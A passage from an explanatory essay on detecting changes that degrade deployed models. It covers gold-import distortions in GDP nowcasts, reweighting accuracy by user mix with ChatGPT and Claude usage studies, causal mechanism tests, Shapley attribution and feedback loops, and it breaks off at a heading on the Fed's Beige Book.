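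Higgins also calculated how large the distortion could have been. If gold imports had stayed at their January and February average through March, they would have exceeded the previous quarter's average by $22.2 billion a month, or about $266 billion a year, which is 0.9% of annual GDP. US growth is reported at an annual rate, so a 0.9% loss in one quarter lowers the growth figure by about 3.6 percentage points. The actual gap between the two versions was a little more than half that, partly because the model's forecast implied lower gold imports in March.

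Swiss trade data could have shown the surge earlier. Refiners in Switzerland were recasting large bars from London into the smaller ones the New York market accepts. Swiss gold exports to the United States rose from under $400 million a month in early 2024 to $17.2 billion in January 2025. The Swiss figures often come out a week to ten days before the US advance report. On that schedule, the January figure would have appeared around 18 to 21 February, while the nowcast was still positive and about two weeks before the full US report. Data on gold stocks at the New York exchange come out even sooner.

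The bank still chose not to build these data into the model because, according to Higgins, they do not come from US government sources and the advance report does not break down the import category that contains the gold. The model now uses the advance report without that category until the full report arrives. This choice is defensible, since the Swiss figure equalled only 60% of January's gold-bar imports and subtracting it would have left a large error. The bank also avoids changing the model's code during a quarter, and had previously made an exception only in spring 2020. But a more than fortyfold rise in Swiss exports would have justified a warning beside the nowcast on 28 February, even without an exact correction.

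Most of the remaining error came from inventories, the goods that firms hold in stock. Both versions forecast that inventories would add 0.30 points to growth, but the official figure was 2.25. The BEA had raised its March inventory estimate to account for the surge in imports, which by one estimate added 1.2 points to growth. Outsiders learned of this adjustment only when the GDP figure came out, so no record of upstream changes could have included it beforehand.

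### Gaps in official statistics

Other US statistics changed in 2025 in ways that were hard to see in the published values. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cut back its price survey and stopped collecting prices in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo. The bureau estimates a missing price from similar items in the same area or, if there are too few, from a broader category or region. By the summer, it was using the cruder second method for about a third of its estimated prices, compared with about a tenth in earlier years. The resulting price changes look plausible and pass any range check, so a forecaster has to track the share of such estimates separately.

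A government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November then stopped the bureau from carrying out the October household survey. As a result, there is no US unemployment rate for that month, the first gap since the monthly series began in 1948. The bureau also published no overall consumer price index for October, and the way it calculated rents amounted to assuming that they had not risen that month, which lowered measured inflation for months afterwards. The Sahm rule uses a three-month average of unemployment, which was missing a month until the figure for January 2026. Interviews for the survey normally take place in the second half of the month, so by late October forecasters could tell from the calendar that the figure due on 7 November would be late or missing.

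### Changes in web sources

Developers train language models on web pages, and many chatbots also search the web as they answer. Both supplies can change while the model stays the same, and a chatbot that loses access to good sources can go on answering fluently from worse ones. In July 2025, Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. In August, after about three months' notice, Microsoft closed the Bing search interface that outside developers had used to find pages.

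A developer can store the address, date and digital fingerprint of each page behind an answer, and run a fixed list of searches every day. Broad measures, such as the share of pages that fail to load or the share that comes from each site, are more practical triggers for an alarm than individual fingerprints, which change too often. If newspapers supplied 30% of retrieved pages last month and 12% this month, the developer should find out why before users complain. The developer can also compare successive collections of training data in this way before training begins.

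Google Flu Trends shows that access to upstream records isn't enough for early warning. Google had made the search-engine changes itself and could have compared their dates with the growing errors.

### Where upstream records fall short

Many upstream changes do no harm. The new troponin test at two Toronto hospitals, for example, caused no reported loss of accuracy. Mackenzie and colleagues found up to seven software versions in use for a single type of breast scanner among 498 UK machines, and some updates probably don't affect the images. A hospital that suspended its model after every update would lose much of the model's benefit. Rerunning the model on a few hundred recent images is more proportionate.

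Providers may also disclose too little. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* says that developers of medical models have little control over scanner updates. Mackenzie and colleagues add that suppliers' notes on these updates are not always complete. The image files record the settings, but often as alphanumeric codes without a key, and each manufacturer stores them in a different place.

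A change in an input does not prove that the input caused the harm. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a score that predicts which US veterans will die or enter hospital within 90 days. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the share who did so fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. Nineteen inputs had shifted markedly, but retraining the model without them did not reduce the drift. The outcome had also become rarer, falling from 3.76% of all veterans scored to 2.97%. Even if the top tenth had still included the same proportion of all cases, this decline would have lowered the 18.3% to about 14.5%, which accounts for nearly all of the fall.

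Some changes in the world don't show up in upstream data. *A global log for medical AI* also followed a model that predicts missed appointments at a New York hospital group. During storms, floods and heat waves, the share of missed appointments rose by an average of 5.46 percentage points, and the model's AUROC fell by as much as 0.084 from an already low 0.646. The booking system could have been working exactly as before, and a weather forecast would have given better warning than any log of the hospital's data.

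## What does a change in a model's users reveal?

A bank knows who is applying for loans long before it knows who will repay. If it has measured its model's accuracy separately for each group of applicants, it can forecast the model's overall accuracy as soon as the mix of applicants changes.

### Forecasting accuracy from the mix

Let wᵢ be group i's share of users and aᵢ the model's accuracy for that group. Then

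overall accuracy = Σ wᵢaᵢ

Suppose the model is right about 95% of applicants with long credit histories (group A) and 75% of those with short ones (group B). When B makes up 5% of applicants, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 75% = 94%. If B grows to 25%, overall accuracy falls to 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 75% = 90%. With two groups, the change in overall accuracy equals the change in B's share times the difference between B's accuracy and A's, here 0.20 × (75 − 95) = −4 percentage points.

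The bank needs no new labels for this forecast. Like the alarm on borrowers' ages, it would come about 100 days before an alarm on the error rate. Unlike the age alarm, it isn't affected by harmless changes. If the model were equally accurate for both groups, a change in their mix wouldn't affect the forecast.

Counting the users in each group can be a more sensitive way to detect a change than monitoring the raw inputs. The monitor in the chest X-ray study was insensitive to an increase in patients over 65, which a hospital could check for directly because it has every patient's age on file.

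The forecast depends on how precisely each group's accuracy was measured. If the bank's test set has 1,000 cases and only 50 come from group B, the 75% accuracy measured for B has a standard error of about 6 points. This matters little while B is rare, because the overall accuracy has a standard error of only 0.7 points. If B's share grows to 25%, that standard error rises to 1.6 points. A developer who expects a small group to grow should therefore collect extra test cases from it in advance.

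### When the forecast fails

No one has measured a model's accuracy on a group that is new to it. If people with no credit history suddenly make up 10% of a bank's applicants, and the model is 94% accurate for everyone else, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 84.6% to 94.6%. Two hundred labelled cases from the new group would be enough to estimate overall accuracy to within about a percentage point. The bank has to wait for those labels, whereas a chatbot's developer can often have people grade a sample of answers within days.

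The same people may also start to use a model differently. Suppose a chatbot answers 97% of everyday questions correctly and 77% of legal ones. If legal questions rise from 10% to 40% of all questions, overall accuracy drops from 95% to 89%, even if no users join or leave. The developer can still forecast this by defining groups by task as well as by type of user. But ten types of user and twenty types of task make 200 combinations, and each needs its own test cases.

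Accuracy can also change within a group, as when higher interest rates sink borrowers who used to manage their debts. Let Δ stand for a change and wᵢ′ for the new shares. The total change is then

Σ Δwᵢ aᵢ + Σ wᵢ′ Δaᵢ

The bank can compute the first sum at once, but has to wait for labels to compute the second. If accuracy turns out to be 86% instead of the forecast 90%, four points of the fall come from the new mix and the other four from worse predictions within the groups. A group's growth can itself make predictions within it worse, because its new members may differ from its old ones. For example, the first applicants with short credit histories may have been recent graduates, and later ones recent immigrants.

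### Users who leave

Users leaving can make a model look better. Suppose group B makes up 250 of a service's 1,000 users, and 210 of them leave because the model serves them badly. Accuracy rises from 90% to 94%, although the model has not improved. The same thing can happen within a group if the users who received wrong answers quit first.

One safeguard is to follow everyone who joined in a given month and keep counting those who leave. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start. The figure excludes people who sent nothing for 28 days after opening an account, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it treats those who quit later. If it left them out, half of the users could have quit while the rest sent 50% more messages, which would produce the same figure even though the whole group was sending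 25% fewer.

Surveying users reveals little about those who have left, because they rarely answer. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who expected most people to ignore automated surveys, or only unhappy users to respond. Complaints therefore make problems among current users look worse than they are and miss the problems of users who have left.

Some of the usage a model loses has only moved to another product. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) notes that technical work is probably shifting to coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, which the ChatGPT figures exclude. If programmers take their hardest problems to an agent, the chatbot's average answer quality may rise simply because it receives easier questions.

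### Who uses chatbots, and for what

Chatbots handle too many kinds of requests to have a single accuracy, but their developers can apply the same formula to the share of answers that graders accept. The mix of users can change quickly. According to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, ChatGPT grew from under 400 million weekly users in January 2025 to nearly 800 million by August. Even if nobody had left, about half of August's users would have been new.

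*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers consumer accounts from the product's launch in November 2022 to July 2025. Language models classified the messages so no researcher had to read them. OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations. Among users whose first names are typical of one gender, the share with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. By the formula, even this 15-point shift would barely change overall accuracy unless the model served the two groups very unequally. A five-point gap in accuracy between them would change the overall figure by only 0.75 points.

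The change in what people use the model for may matter more. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to over 70% of the total. More than two thirds of the growth in non-work use came from shifts within groups of people who had signed up at the same time, rather than from newer groups with different habits. A monitor that only counted new sign-ups would have missed most of this growth. Departures may explain part of the shift, since a group's habits also appear to change when some members leave.

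OpenAI now publishes the study as a regular series. *Signals individual data* (2026), released on 26 October, covers messages up to September 2026. By June, people who mainly wrote in languages other than English made up over half of active users, so a test set written only in English would no longer represent most of them. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) adds that in France and Czechia, people over 35 increased their share of messages by more than ten percentage points in a year. Requests to make or analyse images and other media reached 7.8% of messages worldwide after the release of a new image model. A developer can anticipate that kind of change because the developer sets the release date.

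Anthropic built a tool that can find uses nobody has thought to count. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries into clusters.
3. A second model writes a title and description for each cluster.
4. The system sorts the clusters into a hierarchy, which analysts can browse and colour by features such as growth rate.

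Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Tamkin and colleagues used it on a million real conversations. They also ran it after Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, to look for risks that earlier tests had missed. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a developer could afford to do this daily.

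Clio also supplies the data for the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use the company's model, Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) describes the first edition, which took about a million conversations from seven days and kept only those about work. For a later edition, on usage in November 2025, Anthropic (2026) also had Claude judge how successful each conversation was. These judgements could provide aᵢ for each kind of task without waiting for users to complain, although a model may miss its own mistakes. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled often enough to track usage hour by hour and added a user survey that began in April.

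### Shifts that bear on safety

A small group of users can greatly affect the rate of a rare harm. Suppose a chatbot causes serious harm in one of every 100,000 conversations with adults and 20 of every 100,000 with minors. If minors' share of conversations rises from 2% to 6%, the overall rate rises from 1.38 to 2.14 per 100,000, an increase of 55%. Average answer quality might not change. Rao and colleagues quote a participant who made the same point, that whether the users are children, people in elder care or doctors "changes the stakes".

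OpenAI's public usage figures don't show whether minors are becoming more common among its users, because they include only accounts with a declared age of at least 18. A 15-year-old who claims to be 19 counts as an adult. Gizmodo reports that in the 2025 study, users aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of messages, so many users were close to the age limit.

Emotional support accounts for many messages even though it is a small share of use. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages in the 2025 study. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts the daily total at 2.5 billion. At that volume, 1.9% is nearly 50 million messages a day. Because clinicians have reported delusions linked to chatbots, growth in this category would deserve attention even if its share never reached 5%.

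Unattended agent work matters because nobody may be there to stop a mistake. In early 2026, Anthropic reported that users were learning from Claude or working back and forth with it in just over half of conversations on its chat site, but that automated use dominated the traffic from other companies' software. A separate Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026 included only interactive sessions. OpenAI's public series on individual use leaves out its own coding agent, Codex, so neither source measures the growth of agents running alone.

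People also hand over work with serious consequences. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside teams each study roughly 250,000 conversations. The Stanford team found that over half of Claude conversations involved delegating tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

### Reweighting safety tests

A developer can make an old safety test better reflect current use by reweighting its cases, as the bank can with its old loans. Suppose a model fails 1% of a test's 900 single questions and 8% of its 100 agent tasks, for an average failure rate of 1.7%. If agent tasks grow to 40% of real use, the reweighted rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 8% = 3.8%, more than twice as high, even though the model and its test results haven't changed.

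The safety filters around a model need similar treatment. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's filters flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about extreme sexual and violent novels, but 31% in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Not every conversation in those clusters necessarily broke the rules. Still, if users moved from the first activity to the second, the filters would flag fewer conversations, and the platform would look safer even though it was not.

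It is harder to establish whether developers reweight their safety tests in this way. Anthropic did something similar in one test, where clusters of real use informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks, according to *Clio*, an entry in an online index to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. But that test measured which tasks the model prefers, as part of a welfare assessment, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic reweighted its safety scores.

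Weighting by frequency would also be wrong for some dangers. A request for help with a biological weapon might appear once in ten million conversations, so a test weighted by frequency would barely count it. Developers need separate tests for such cases.

### Privacy and detail

Measures that protect users' privacy also hide small clusters of conversations. Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations and a new use appears in one of every 100,000. A sample of a million conversations would contain about ten examples, so Clio would discard the cluster. Even if the new use doubled every month, it would take more than two months to reach the minimum.

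Anthropic drops this minimum when it runs Clio for safety purposes, and a few authorised staff can trace those results to individual accounts. The company can therefore detect changes that outside researchers can't, though Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Aggregation doesn't guarantee privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted medical details from up to 65% of the artificial chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio.

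OpenAI protects its public series with *differential privacy* by adding random noise to the counts. Its guide to the data gives the privacy parameter ε as 2. Apart from a tiny probability of failure, this means that adding or removing any one message can change the probability of a published result by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4.

The small sample also limits detail. The guide describes a sample of 100,000 messages a month. A group that sends 1% of them contributes 1,000, and a topic that makes up 2% of that group's messages appears about 20 times. A count of 30 would suggest a 50% increase, but chance alone produces a count that high about one month in fifty. Anyone watching several hundred such combinations would get several false alarms a month, even without the added noise.

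Outsiders also get usage data later than the developer, which can look at its own traffic the same day. OpenAI published its September figures in late October, and Anthropic's report on November 2025 came out in mid-January.

### Inferring who users are

Most of these figures rest on guesses about people from limited clues. OpenAI infers gender only from first names that belong to one gender more than 95% of the time, so it leaves out everyone with a less distinctive name. Text can be just as ambiguous, since a request to explain photosynthesis to a ten-year-old could come from a teacher, a parent or a child. Some accounts don't represent separate people. Clio uncovered a network of automated accounts using Claude to produce spam for search engines, and such a network could look like a sudden increase in new users.

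A developer can sometimes estimate a group's size without knowing who belongs to it. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of minors and 5% of adults from their writing. If minors make up 2% of users, it flags 6.7% of all users. Only about a quarter of those flagged are minors, so the flags are a poor basis for restricting accounts. But if the flagged share rises to 10.1%, the earlier calculation for estimating the default rate from the bank's flags gives a new share of minors of 6%. This estimate is valid only if the classifier's error rates stay the same, and they could change if, for example, adults begin to write more like teenagers.

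The classifier can also change. Tamkin and colleagues planned to keep moving Clio to the latest Claude models, and a newer model may sort the same conversations differently. Anthropic found that the wording of a question can also put conversations in misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch when nobody is allowed to read the originals. The outside teams tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked on WildChat failed on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. Before treating a jump in a category as a change in the model's users, a developer should run the old and new classifiers on the same conversations.

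## Can causal mechanisms be monitored directly?

The bank can forecast the effect of a new mix of applicants, but not a change in how each kind of applicant behaves. Borrowers with identical files may default more often because debts have become harder to repay, or because the law has made it easier to avoid repaying them. Causal monitoring tries to distinguish such changes by separately checking each step that leads to the outcome. Some steps happen long before the label arrives, so checking them can also give early warning.

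### One mechanism for each variable

A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A variable's direct causes are its *parents*, and its *causal mechanism* is the process that sets its value given those parents. If the graph has no loops and leaves out no common causes, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per mechanism:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Π P(Xⱼ | parents of Xⱼ)

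There are many other ways to split a joint distribution, but this one has the advantage that each factor describes a separate process, which can change without affecting the others (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, *Why did the distribution change?*, 2021). This leads to the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis, that a real change usually alters only a few mechanisms even when it affects many variables.

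Suppose heavy debts make borrowers more likely to miss their second instalment, and missing it makes default more likely because late fees pile up. Assume for now that debts affect default in no other way. The graph is then heavy debts → missed instalment → default. Each of the three changes in the table alters one mechanism.

| | Before | More indebted applicants | Higher interest rates | Easier bankruptcy |
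|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers with heavy debts | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Miss second instalment, if heavy debts | 20% | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| Miss second instalment, if not | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Default, if they missed it | 51% | 51% | 51% | 70% |
| Default, if they did not | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| All borrowers who miss it | 8% | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| All borrowers who default | 5% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |

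When applicants have more debt, heavy debts, missed instalments and defaults all become more common, so monitors on the three variables would all raise alarms. But borrowers with a given level of debt miss instalments as often as before, and borrowers who miss an instalment go on to default as often as before. Only the mechanism that determines how much debt applicants have has changed. Higher interest rates and easier bankruptcy lead to the same default rate through different mechanisms.

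### Testing one mechanism at a time

To test a mechanism, Budhathoki and colleagues pool the old and new records, add a column A marking each record's period, and test whether each variable is independent of A given its parents. If the period still helps to predict whether a borrower misses an instalment when the bank already knows the borrower's debts, the mechanism behind missed instalments has changed. Hinder and colleagues characterise concept shift in the same way, as a label that still depends on time once the inputs are known. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides separate tests for changes in X, Y, X given Y, and Y given X, with comparable scores so that users can see which change is largest.

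Testing a mechanism can also reveal a change faster than monitoring a variable as a whole. Suppose again that the bank makes 100 loans a day and accepts one false alarm per 1,000 days. If higher interest rates raise missed instalments from 8% to 11% overall, the bank needs about 21 days' worth of loans to detect the change, according to the CUSUM formula. If it monitors only borrowers with heavy debts, whose missed instalments rise from 20% to 35%, it needs eight days' worth.

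The easiest mechanisms to test are those in the bank's own software, because its engineers know which inputs go into each calculation. Leest and colleagues give the example of a program that converts payment codes into payment types. If developers store both, they can check without any labels whether the same payment code still produces the same type.

### Dividing a change among mechanisms

Sparse change is only a hypothesis. Budhathoki and colleagues say that mechanisms "always change" in a large system, such as a supply chain whose software teams constantly release updates. In such a system, tests would flag many variables, and engineers would need to know which matter most.

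Suppose more indebted people apply and interest rates rise at the same time. The default rate rises from 5% to 9.5%. If we change the applicants first, they add 1.5 percentage points and the interest rates then add 3. In the opposite order, the interest rates add 1.5 and the applicants add 3. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain, averages over all possible orders, so it attributes 2.25 points to each mechanism.

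A Shapley attribution with K explanatory variables requires estimates for 2ᴷ⁺¹ combinations of old and new mechanisms, or 2,048 when K is ten, according to *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024). Changing each mechanism once, in causal order, requires only ten. But this shortcut would attribute 1.5 points to the applicants and 3 to the interest rates, although neither should get more of the credit.

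Budhathoki and colleagues tested their method on simulated systems of two to five variables, where they knew the correct attributions. With 1,000 observations from each period, the estimated attributions were close to the truth when they fitted the mechanisms with linear regression, which matched the form of the true mechanisms. When they used boosted decision trees, a more flexible method, the errors grew with the size of the change. The accuracy of an attribution therefore depends on how well the mechanisms are fitted.

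They also applied the method to 30,718 records from the 1994 US census, comparing men and women instead of two periods. Their graph had arrows from education to occupation and income, and from occupation to income. The method attributed almost all of the income gap to differences in occupation among people with the same education. There is no known right answer to check this against. The data also recorded level of education but not subject, so if men and women with the same level had studied different subjects, some of the difference attributed to occupation would really have come from education.

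### Explaining a fall in accuracy

A large change in a mechanism may barely affect a model, and some changes improve its accuracy. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the Shapley value to divide the change in a model's performance among the mechanisms. The method reweights old labelled cases to estimate how the model would perform if only certain mechanisms had changed, then averages each mechanism's effect over all the orders in which the mechanisms could change.

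In one test, the researchers trained a model on intensive-care patients in the US Midwest to predict deaths, then applied it to 250 patients in the South. They had left some older Midwestern patients out of the training data, so they knew one cause of the loss in advance. The Brier score, for which lower is better, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or about 30%, to age. Adding older patients to the training data removed 37% of the rise. In another test, on tissue images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the lost accuracy to changes in the images and little to changes in how the images relate to diagnoses.

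Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, need no causal graph, but they divide the loss only between changes in X and changes in Y given X. The two relations between X and Y can be compared only where old and new inputs overlap. Cai and colleagues therefore train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, and give the most weight to cases it can't place. The rise in error splits into three parts:

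- more frequent hard cases of a familiar kind
- a changed relation between input and outcome
- poor performance on unfamiliar cases

Suppose the bank's error rate rises from 5% to 10%. On the kinds of files that appear in both periods, the error rate is 6% with the old outcomes and 9% with the new ones. The three parts of the increase are then 1, 3 and 1 percentage points.

Each part suggests a different remedy. Cai and colleagues tested these remedies on models that predict employment from census data. When people aged 25 or under were overrepresented in the training data, reweighting the data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody older, the model needed new data on older people, which raised its accuracy from 66% to 73%. A third model, trained in West Virginia without data on education, was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate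 in Maryland. Much of the loss occurred because the relation between input and outcome had changed, as Marylanders tend to be more educated. Adding education to the West Virginian data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

These methods differ in what they need, and so in when the bank can use them.

| Method | Needs a causal graph | Needs new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test each mechanism | Yes | Only for the outcome's mechanism |
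| Attribute a change in one variable | Yes | Only if that variable is the outcome |
| Attribute a change in performance to mechanisms | Yes | Yes |
| Split a change in performance between X and Y given X | No | Yes |

The last two methods diagnose a fall in accuracy after it has shown up in the labels. They can save weeks of investigation, but they don't raise the first alarm earlier. For early warning, the bank has to test mechanisms whose results it can observe before the labels arrive.

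### How common is concept shift?

Early tests of mechanisms matter most if concept shift is common, since a pure concept shift changes the relation between input and outcome without changing the inputs. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, introduced a collection of real datasets called WhyShift to measure how common it is. They trained models in one setting, applied them in another, and used Cai and colleagues' method to separate the loss of accuracy due to concept shift from the loss due to changed inputs. Among 169 pairs of settings where accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points, concept shift caused most of the loss in 80% according to the paper's introduction and 87.2% according to a later section.

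Almost all of these pairs compare places, such as California with Puerto Rico or New York's taxis with Bogotá's. In the main comparison over time, a model of public health insurance coverage trained on 2010 data lost 6.4 points of accuracy when applied to 2017 data. Concept shift accounted for only 13% of that loss. This case is closer to the monitoring problem than the others, because a deployed model usually stays in one place while time passes. But one comparison can't establish how common concept shift is over time.

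The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends the collection to eight datasets and 172 pairs. Concept shift is still the most common kind of shift, and algorithms designed to withstand shifts do no better than ordinary ones. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, which covers 15 prediction tasks, instead finds that losses are strongly related to label shift, a change in how common each outcome is. The two findings can be compatible, because under label shift a change in the default rate also changes the risk of a borrower with a given file.

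Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause many of these concept shifts, as education did in Maryland. In such cases, if the bank starts to record the missing variable, later changes in that variable become covariate shift, which the bank can detect on the day people apply, without waiting for labels.

### Early outcomes as stand-ins for the label

A missed second instalment, which comes well before the default label, can serve as an early outcome. The bank can combine new data on missed instalments with the old relation between missed instalments and default:

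P_new(Y | X) = Σₘ P_old(Y | X, m) × P_new(m | X)

Here m is the early outcome, which is 1 if the borrower missed the instalment and 0 if not. After interest rates rise, the estimated default risk of borrowers with heavy debts is 0.35 × 51% + 0.65 × 1% = 18.5%, up from 11%. If the model still predicts 11% for them, the bank knows the model's predictions are too low.

An alarm on missed instalments among these borrowers would sound about 68 days after the change, including 60 days of waiting for the second instalment to fall due. An alarm on defaults in the same group would sound after about 385 days, more than ten months later.

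A missed instalment can trigger an alarm as long as it is related to default. To stand in for the label in an estimate of accuracy, it has to meet stricter conditions:

- The relation between the early outcome and the label, given the inputs, stays the same. If bankruptcy becomes easier, the true default risk of borrowers with heavy debts rises to 14.8%, but the estimate stays at 11% because they miss no more instalments than before.
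- The early outcome keeps its meaning. If the bank lets everyone skip the second instalment, nobody misses it, and the estimated risk falls to 1% although borrowers are no better off.
- The old data include enough cases with each combination of inputs and early outcome.
- The bank observes the early outcome for all borrowers, or for a random sample of them.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to end a trial before enough patients have died to compare treatments. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a stand-in for the final outcome must capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. Around the same time, a trial found that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack increased deaths, although doctors had taken the suppression as a sign that the drugs would save lives. In monitoring, the change in the world takes the place of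 the treatment. If a factory closes five months after its workers took out loans, their second instalments don't reflect the closure.

Waiting for the sixth instalment would capture more of what happens to borrowers but give the bank four months less warning. The bank can also check the first condition whenever a group of loans reaches twelve months, but that check comes as late as any other based on labels.

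### Models that change their own labels

A model's predictions can also change the mechanism behind the outcome. A bank that charges higher interest to borrowers its model rates as risky may push some of them into default, which makes the predictions look better than they were. In medicine, acting on predictions often makes them look worse, because doctors try to prevent what the model predicts.

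*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. Clinicians who see a high risk can book a follow-up appointment. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would return without an appointment, and an appointment halves a patient's risk. If clinicians ignore the model, its precision is 40%. If they come to trust it and give appointments to 80 typical flagged patients, 16 of those 80 return, as do 8 of the other 20. Precision falls to 24%, although the model is as good as before at predicting who would return without an appointment.

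The hospital can correct for this if it assigns appointments at random with known probabilities. In the example, each flagged patient had a 20% chance of getting no appointment, and 8 of the patients without one returned. Dividing 8 by 0.2 gives an estimate of 40 flagged patients who would have returned if none had received an appointment.

If clinicians decide for themselves, the hospital has to estimate these probabilities from its records. That works only if the records include every factor that affects both the decision and the outcome, and if every kind of patient has some chance of going without an appointment. The second condition is less likely to hold when the model is accurate, because clinicians may then follow it every time.

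Feng and colleagues simulated a sudden rise in patients' risk after the first 500 patients and compared six monitoring procedures, all variants of CUSUM. Each procedure used data from either random assignment or clinicians' own decisions, and applied one of three criteria: the model's average performance, its performance in chosen subgroups, or whether its predicted risks were too extreme in any subgroup, given the care patients received. The third criterion needs no division by probabilities, and it was consistently the best at detecting the change.

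A simple monitor that ignored the effect of appointments performed inconsistently. It was the fastest to detect a rise in risk for all patients, partly because its measured precision had already fallen when the hospital began to use the model, so it would tend to raise an alarm even if nothing else changed. In other simulations it was among the slowest. Randomly assigning appointments sped up detection when the change affected patients with appointments, but slowed it when the change affected those without, because it left fewer of them to observe. Feng and colleagues conclude that checking for overly extreme predictions, while leaving clinicians free to decide who gets appointments, is a reasonable choice for this model. The hospital would still have to wait 30 days for each label.

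A model's own predictions can cause drift. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this feedback, lists a detector, CB-PDD, designed to distinguish such drift from drift with outside causes.

### The Lucas critique

Economists faced the same problem when governments used statistical models to choose policies. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that relationships in past data depend partly on people's expectations, which change when policy changes. A model fitted under the old policy can therefore fail under the new one, even if it fits past data well.

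The standard example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. In a simplified version,

unemployment = 5% − (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose people expect 2% inflation. In years when it reaches 4%, prices rise faster than wages, so firms hire more workers and unemployment falls from 5% to 3%. A government that looks only at the data on inflation and unemployment may conclude that 4% inflation will keep unemployment at 3%. But if it keeps inflation at 4%, people come to expect it and ask for higher wages, and unemployment returns to 5%.

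Expected inflation, which the government's model left out, changed while the mechanism in the equation stayed the same. Lucas wanted economists to base their models on things that policy doesn't alter, such as people's preferences and the technology available to firms. A central bank can also measure expected inflation by surveying households, and so learn before unemployment rises that the old relation is about to fail.

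Deployed models can provoke the same response. If applicants learn that the bank favours low credit-card balances, some will borrow from relatives to clear their cards for a week. A low balance then no longer shows that someone manages money carefully. Google Flu Trends had a related problem, because Google's own changes to its search engine altered the searches that Flu Trends counted.

### Wrong graphs and hidden variables

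All tests of separate mechanisms depend on the causal graph. Suppose the bank's analysts draw the arrows backwards, from default to missed instalment to heavy debts. When more indebted people apply, only one true mechanism changes, but all three of the analysts' factors do:

- The default rate rises from 5% to 6.5%.
- The share of defaulters who missed the second instalment rises from 82% to 86%.
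- The share of people with heavy debts among those who missed it rises from 50% to 73%.

The analysts would look for three causes when there is only one. When Zhang and colleagues gave their method a wrong graph, it similarly attributed the change to two factors, although the correct graph gave a simpler explanation.

Data from a single period often can't determine the direction of the arrows in a causal graph, because a chain and its reverse fit equally well. Budhathoki and colleagues used an algorithm to find which census variables were connected, then chose the directions from their own knowledge. Randomised experiments can sometimes determine the direction, but a bank can't assign heavy debts to people at random. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) describes the same Shapley method and still assumes that the graph is correct.

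Hidden variables are harder to deal with, because they can make a monitor flag the wrong mechanism even when every arrow in the graph points in the right direction. If the bank doesn't record job losses, a wave of layoffs looks like a change in how people with a given level of debt repay their loans. The alarm is still useful, since these borrowers are riskier, but staff who trust the diagnosis may look for a cause in the bank's repayment terms.

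Even with the right graph and no hidden variables, the bank can't test the last mechanism, from missed instalment to default, without labels or a later proxy for them. If bankruptcy becomes easier, applications and early instalments look the same as before. The change would show up months later, in the first defaults after the reform, but a lawyer at the bank could have learned of it earlier by reading the bill before it passed.

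## Do experts notice first?

Nurses, loan officers and shopkeepers often notice a change when it has produced only a handful of odd cases, and may mention it to a colleague long before anyone counts them. Few organisations keep such remarks, which makes it hard to test whether they give useful warning, but the US Federal Reserve has kept more than fifty years of them.

### The Beige Book

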